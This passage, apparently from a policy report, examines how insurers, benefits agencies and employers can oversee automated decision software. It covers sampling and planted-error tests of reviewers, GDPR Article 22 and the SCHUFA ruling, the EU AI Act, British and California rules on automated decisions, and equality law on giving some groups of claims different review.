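The incentives favor letting software approve claims alone. Patients get an answer sooner, physicians have more time for the remaining cases, and the insurer bears most of the cost of mistakes. To protect itself, the insurer will want to check a sample of automatic approvals, because a clinic that learns which diagnosis codes are approved may overuse them. The main exception is treatment that could seriously injure a patient who doesn't need it. The patient's doctor has already judged that treatment worthwhile, but the insurer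 should at least check that its software doesn't approve known dangers, such as two drugs that interact badly.

Denials are harder, because the software still decides which claims reach a physician. If every claim in the queue is one the software declined to approve, physicians will come to expect denial to be correct. An insurer could reduce this effect by mixing in some unmarked claims that the software would have approved. These would also serve as planted errors, since a physician who denies most of them is not reading the files.

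Careful review also takes time, and a slow answer can harm a patient waiting in hospital for a place in a nursing facility as much as a refusal can. A state that requires a human decision should set a deadline, and if the insurer misses it, the software's approval or the treating doctor's request should take effect. Otherwise an insurer could save money by employing too few physicians to review claims promptly.

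Insurers should not be the only ones to run these tests, since they gain from a low catch rate. A state regulator could draw the sample of denials each quarter, have independent physicians review it and charge the insurer for the work. If more than, say, 5 per cent of the denials for a particular medical test or type of stay were wrong, the insurer would have to reopen every denial of that kind, whether or not the patient had appealed. In the example of the $350 claims, it would have to pay the 950 patients who never complained.

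## What the law allows in the European Union, Britain and California

The American insurance statutes require a clinician only when an insurer refuses care. The European Union, Britain and California also have rules that cover many kinds of decision, including loans, benefits and dismissals. Most of these rules apply to each decision separately, so an organisation that stops reviewing one segment needs a legal basis for automating that segment, even if people carefully check the others.

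### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. There are three exceptions:

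- The decision is necessary to enter into or carry out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights.
- The person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review happens after the decision and only if the person asks for it, so, like any appeal, it misses decisions that people don't contest. In Michigan, claimants appealed only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings.

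A benefits agency can rarely use the first exception, because it has no contract with claimants. Consent is also doubtful when a claimant needs the money for rent. The agency would normally need legislation, which could authorise automatic approvals and leave denials to staff. Article 22 itself doesn't set a maximum error rate, and even a system that is wrong only once in a thousand cases needs one of the three exceptions.

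### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders scores predicting whether people will repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

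In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which calculated the score, would not have to explain it, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how it was calculated.

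The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. A national law that authorises automated decisions must include measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, as well as a right to human intervention.

After this judgment, a person's final signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22. By that reasoning, Allegheny County's risk score would probably not count as a decision, because workers closed 29 per cent of the reports that it correctly marked for mandatory investigation. A list would probably count as one if doctors signed its results in batches without opening the files.

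However, agreement with the score is a crude test of whether loan officers make real decisions, because careful officers will also agree with an excellent score. A planted-error test would be better evidence, but the CJEU did not need to rule on what evidence would be sufficient.

The German court's finding also concerned only low scores. Bank staff might examine applicants with good scores and refuse some of them. The judgment does not settle whether the score would then be only evidence for those applicants, while still being a decision for applicants with low scores.

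### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. The three exceptions would remain, but an organisation could use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. That would be a substantial change, because European regulators have strictly interpreted the current requirement that the automated decision be necessary for the contract.

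AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from the general ban, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, made a similar criticism. National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have shared some of these doubts. Their first compromise text appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

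The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes changes on scientific research, pseudonymised data and AI development, but none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks cannot begin until it does. The existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment still apply.

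### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems instead of individual decisions. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include assessing people for public benefits, credit and jobs. Under Article 14, the maker has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
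- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. It doesn't generally require anyone to examine every output, so it allows a policy that differs by segment. Article 13 requires the maker's instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

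Article 14 of the EU AI Act is weak on automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Staff can be fully aware of this bias and still accept wrong outputs. The article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, and it doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure that share.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. An organisation should hide the first verdict from the second reviewer to keep the second check independent.

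Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. Amendments, adopted on 29 June 2026 according to the Society for Computers & Law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they begin on 2 August 2028. The delay doesn't affect Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies.

### Britain's wider permission

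Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 substituted Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions made from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls the result "a right of challenge with safeguards" in place of a prohibition with exceptions, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

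| Solely automated decisions with significant effects | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Using ordinary personal data | Banned unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits them | Allowed on most legal grounds, with safeguards |
| Using sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest set out in law | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority |
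| Human review on request | Yes | Yes |

Sensitive data, which both laws call "special category" data, includes ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The stricter British rules apply even if a decision is based only partly on such data. A British screening programme that wanted software to clear mammograms without a radiologist would therefore probably need each woman's explicit consent or specific legal authority, however good the evidence from trials. If the programme relied on consent, it would still need a person to read the scans of women who declined.

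For ordinary data, an agency must tell people about the particular decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives organisations up to a month to act on such requests, and another two months for complex ones. Three months is a long time for a family whose benefit has stopped, so an agency that automates denials would need to answer much faster than the rules require.

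### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Under British law, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". According to the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer must understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. These requirements rule out most nominal review, including review by a clerk who can only pass on the computer's answer.

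The ICO adds that reviewers should meet this standard every time, so spot checks are not enough. Auditing a sample may show that a system is accurate, but each decision outside the sample is still solely automated. A renewal is also solely automated if a physician checks it after the pharmacy has received it, as in the later stages of Utah's plan. If the company in Utah operated in Britain, it would need to meet the rules for automated decisions from stage two onwards.

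At least for ordinary data, the benefits agency in the earlier example could still stop reviewing wage earners' approvals if it offered those claimants the safeguards, and it could keep its reviewers for denials. The rules would still apply if it automated only approvals, because the ICO counts both approving and refusing a benefit as significant decisions. The Data Protection Act's separate rules for law enforcement, set out under *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), cover only decisions with adverse effects. That narrower scope fits the evidence on error types better, because people rarely need protection from a decision in their favour.

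The ICO's guidance on automated decisions is not final. The consultation closed in May 2026 and the final version was due that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In November, the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the guidance as forthcoming. The guidance will inform a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. The code is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq.

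### Accuracy by language on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring figures for each segment. Online platforms that use software to find and remove illegal or prohibited posts must publish indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break these indicators down by official EU language, so poor accuracy in one language, such as Maltese, is visible even if accuracy in English is good.

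A single accuracy figure for Maltese would still not show whether the software removes too many harmless posts or misses too many illegal ones. If a platform counts as errors only the removals it reverses after a complaint, the figure will also have the same defect as insurers' appeal statistics.

Platforms may remove a post without a person looking at it. If the user complains, the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. This is reasonable when a post can go back up the next day, but less adequate for a candidate whose post disappears the day before an election.

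### California's privacy and employment rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, people in making significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work and health care. Companies that use such technology must comply by January 2027. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the company must notify people in advance and generally let them opt out. It can refuse the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules cover only businesses, so they don't apply to the state's benefit offices or courts.

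Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on automated decisions about workers in October 2025, calling it "overly broad" and citing these regulations, which he thought already covered part of the problem (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). On 30 September 2026 he signed a narrower version, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which covers only discipline and dismissal, not hiring, promotion or pay.

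From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If the employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the result with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. The employer may not use a result the reviewer can't corroborate. It must also tell the worker in writing that it used the system and that a person confirmed the output.

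The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags a worker for chronic absence. The reviewer opens the file and finds that the worker was on legally protected leave. The reviewer supplies a fact the software lacked, as officers in Australia used to do when they obtained payslips.

Corroboration is a better standard than a signature because it requires evidence beyond the score. It may still encourage automation bias, since a reviewer trying to confirm an accusation may look mainly for facts that support it. The National Law Review notes that the law does not define "primarily relies". An employer could avoid the duty to corroborate the score by claiming that it was only one of several factors.

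Like the insurance statutes, SB 947 requires human review only of decisions that go against the person affected. An employer can let software decide not to discipline a worker, but a person must review any decision to fire one before it takes effect.

### Collecting data on ethnicity and disability

An agency can easily divide claims by type of income, but to measure errors by ethnicity or disability it needs sensitive data, which the GDPR forbids it to process unless a specific exception applies. There are good reasons for this restriction. Thieves could steal a file that lists claimants by ethnic origin, a later government could misuse it, and some claimants will fear that their answers will influence the decision.

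But an agency without this data may never discover that its system fails one group. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the English Court of Appeal ruled that the police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to check whether their facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer reviewed every match, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for checking the software, partly because people also misidentify faces. Public bodies in Britain therefore cannot assume that human review excuses them from measuring bias.

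In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, provided, among other conditions, that they do not use it for decisions about a particular person. An agency could calculate its error rate for each ethnic group, but it could not rely on this permission to choose which claimants get a reviewer.

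In the EU, the AI Act lets makers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, restrict access to the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use the systems. A benefits agency would need that extension to test its own results. The Council of the EU's draft *Digital Omnibus* (2026) also lists detecting and removing bias as an example of a purpose that can benefit society, but organisations that need sensitive data for this must still find an exception in the GDPR or another law.

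California employment law bars employers from using an automated decision system to infer a worker's protected status, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. An employer that wants to compare error rates by ethnicity would do better to ask staff to state their ethnicity voluntarily.

An audit has to be larger if claimants can choose whether to say which group they belong to. At the earlier break-even error rate of 2.95 per cent, an agency needs at least 101 claims from a group, all free of errors, to clear it. If the group makes up 5 per cent of claimants and the agency has no record of who belongs to it, a random sample needs about 2,020 claims to include 101 from the group. If only 60 per cent of claimants answer the question, the sample needs about 3,370. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't,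 so the agency should check whether their overall error rates are similar.

### Giving groups different review

If the audit finds that the system wrongly denies far more claims from one ethnic group, having people review only that group's claims to correct this may itself be discrimination.

In the closest British precedent, extra scrutiny harmed the people who received it. In the early 2000s, British immigration officers at Prague airport questioned Roma travellers for longer and more intrusively than others, because they thought Roma were more likely to claim asylum. In 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that this was unlawful racial discrimination and that a statistical difference between groups did not justify treating an individual with more suspicion. The CJEU reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* in 2011, when it struck down an exemption that let insurers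 use statistics to charge men and women different premiums.

A defender of group-based review can answer that the officers in Prague were looking for reasons to turn people away, whereas a benefits reviewer can restore money the machine wrongly withheld. EU law also defines equal treatment as treating comparable situations alike and different situations differently. If the machine is wrong in 22 per cent of one group's cases and 1 per cent of another's, the two groups are arguably in different situations. Deciding every case automatically would leave one group with most of the harm.

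This argument is strong morally but weaker legally. Review can delay a payment or turn up a reason to refuse it, so the group that gets reviewers does not always benefit. Claimants outside the group lose the chance to have a mistake corrected before it takes effect. In Britain, a good motive does not excuse direct racial discrimination. The Equality Act 2010 does permit proportionate "positive action" to overcome a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic, but it is unsettled whether an extra reviewer would qualify.

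The answer depends heavily on how an agency defines its segments. Under British equality law, the likely position is:

| Segment defined by | Can the agency give it different review? |
|---|---|
| Type of income, or approval against denial | Generally yes |
| Foreign documents | Yes, if this is a proportionate way to prevent errors, because it affects some nationalities more than others |
| Age | Yes, if proportionate |
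| Disability | Yes, if it favours disabled people |
| Ethnicity | Probably not, unless it qualifies as positive action |

When an agency uses foreign documents or age to decide which cases people review, the error rates are part of its legal justification. An agency that can show a 22 per cent error rate for foreign documents, against 1.2 per cent for wage earners, has a much better defence than one that only suspects a difference. It would also have to show that its reviewers catch those errors, because a check that delays people's payments without correcting mistakes would be hard to defend as proportionate.

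It is safer to find out why the machine fails and route cases by that cause. If the machine confuses people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, the agency can send a reviewer every claim in which the name differs between documents, whatever the claimant's origin. It can then use the ethnic data from its audit to check whether the gap has closed. If a large gap remains and nobody can explain it, the agency can lawfully protect the affected group by reviewing everyone's claims until it repairs the system.
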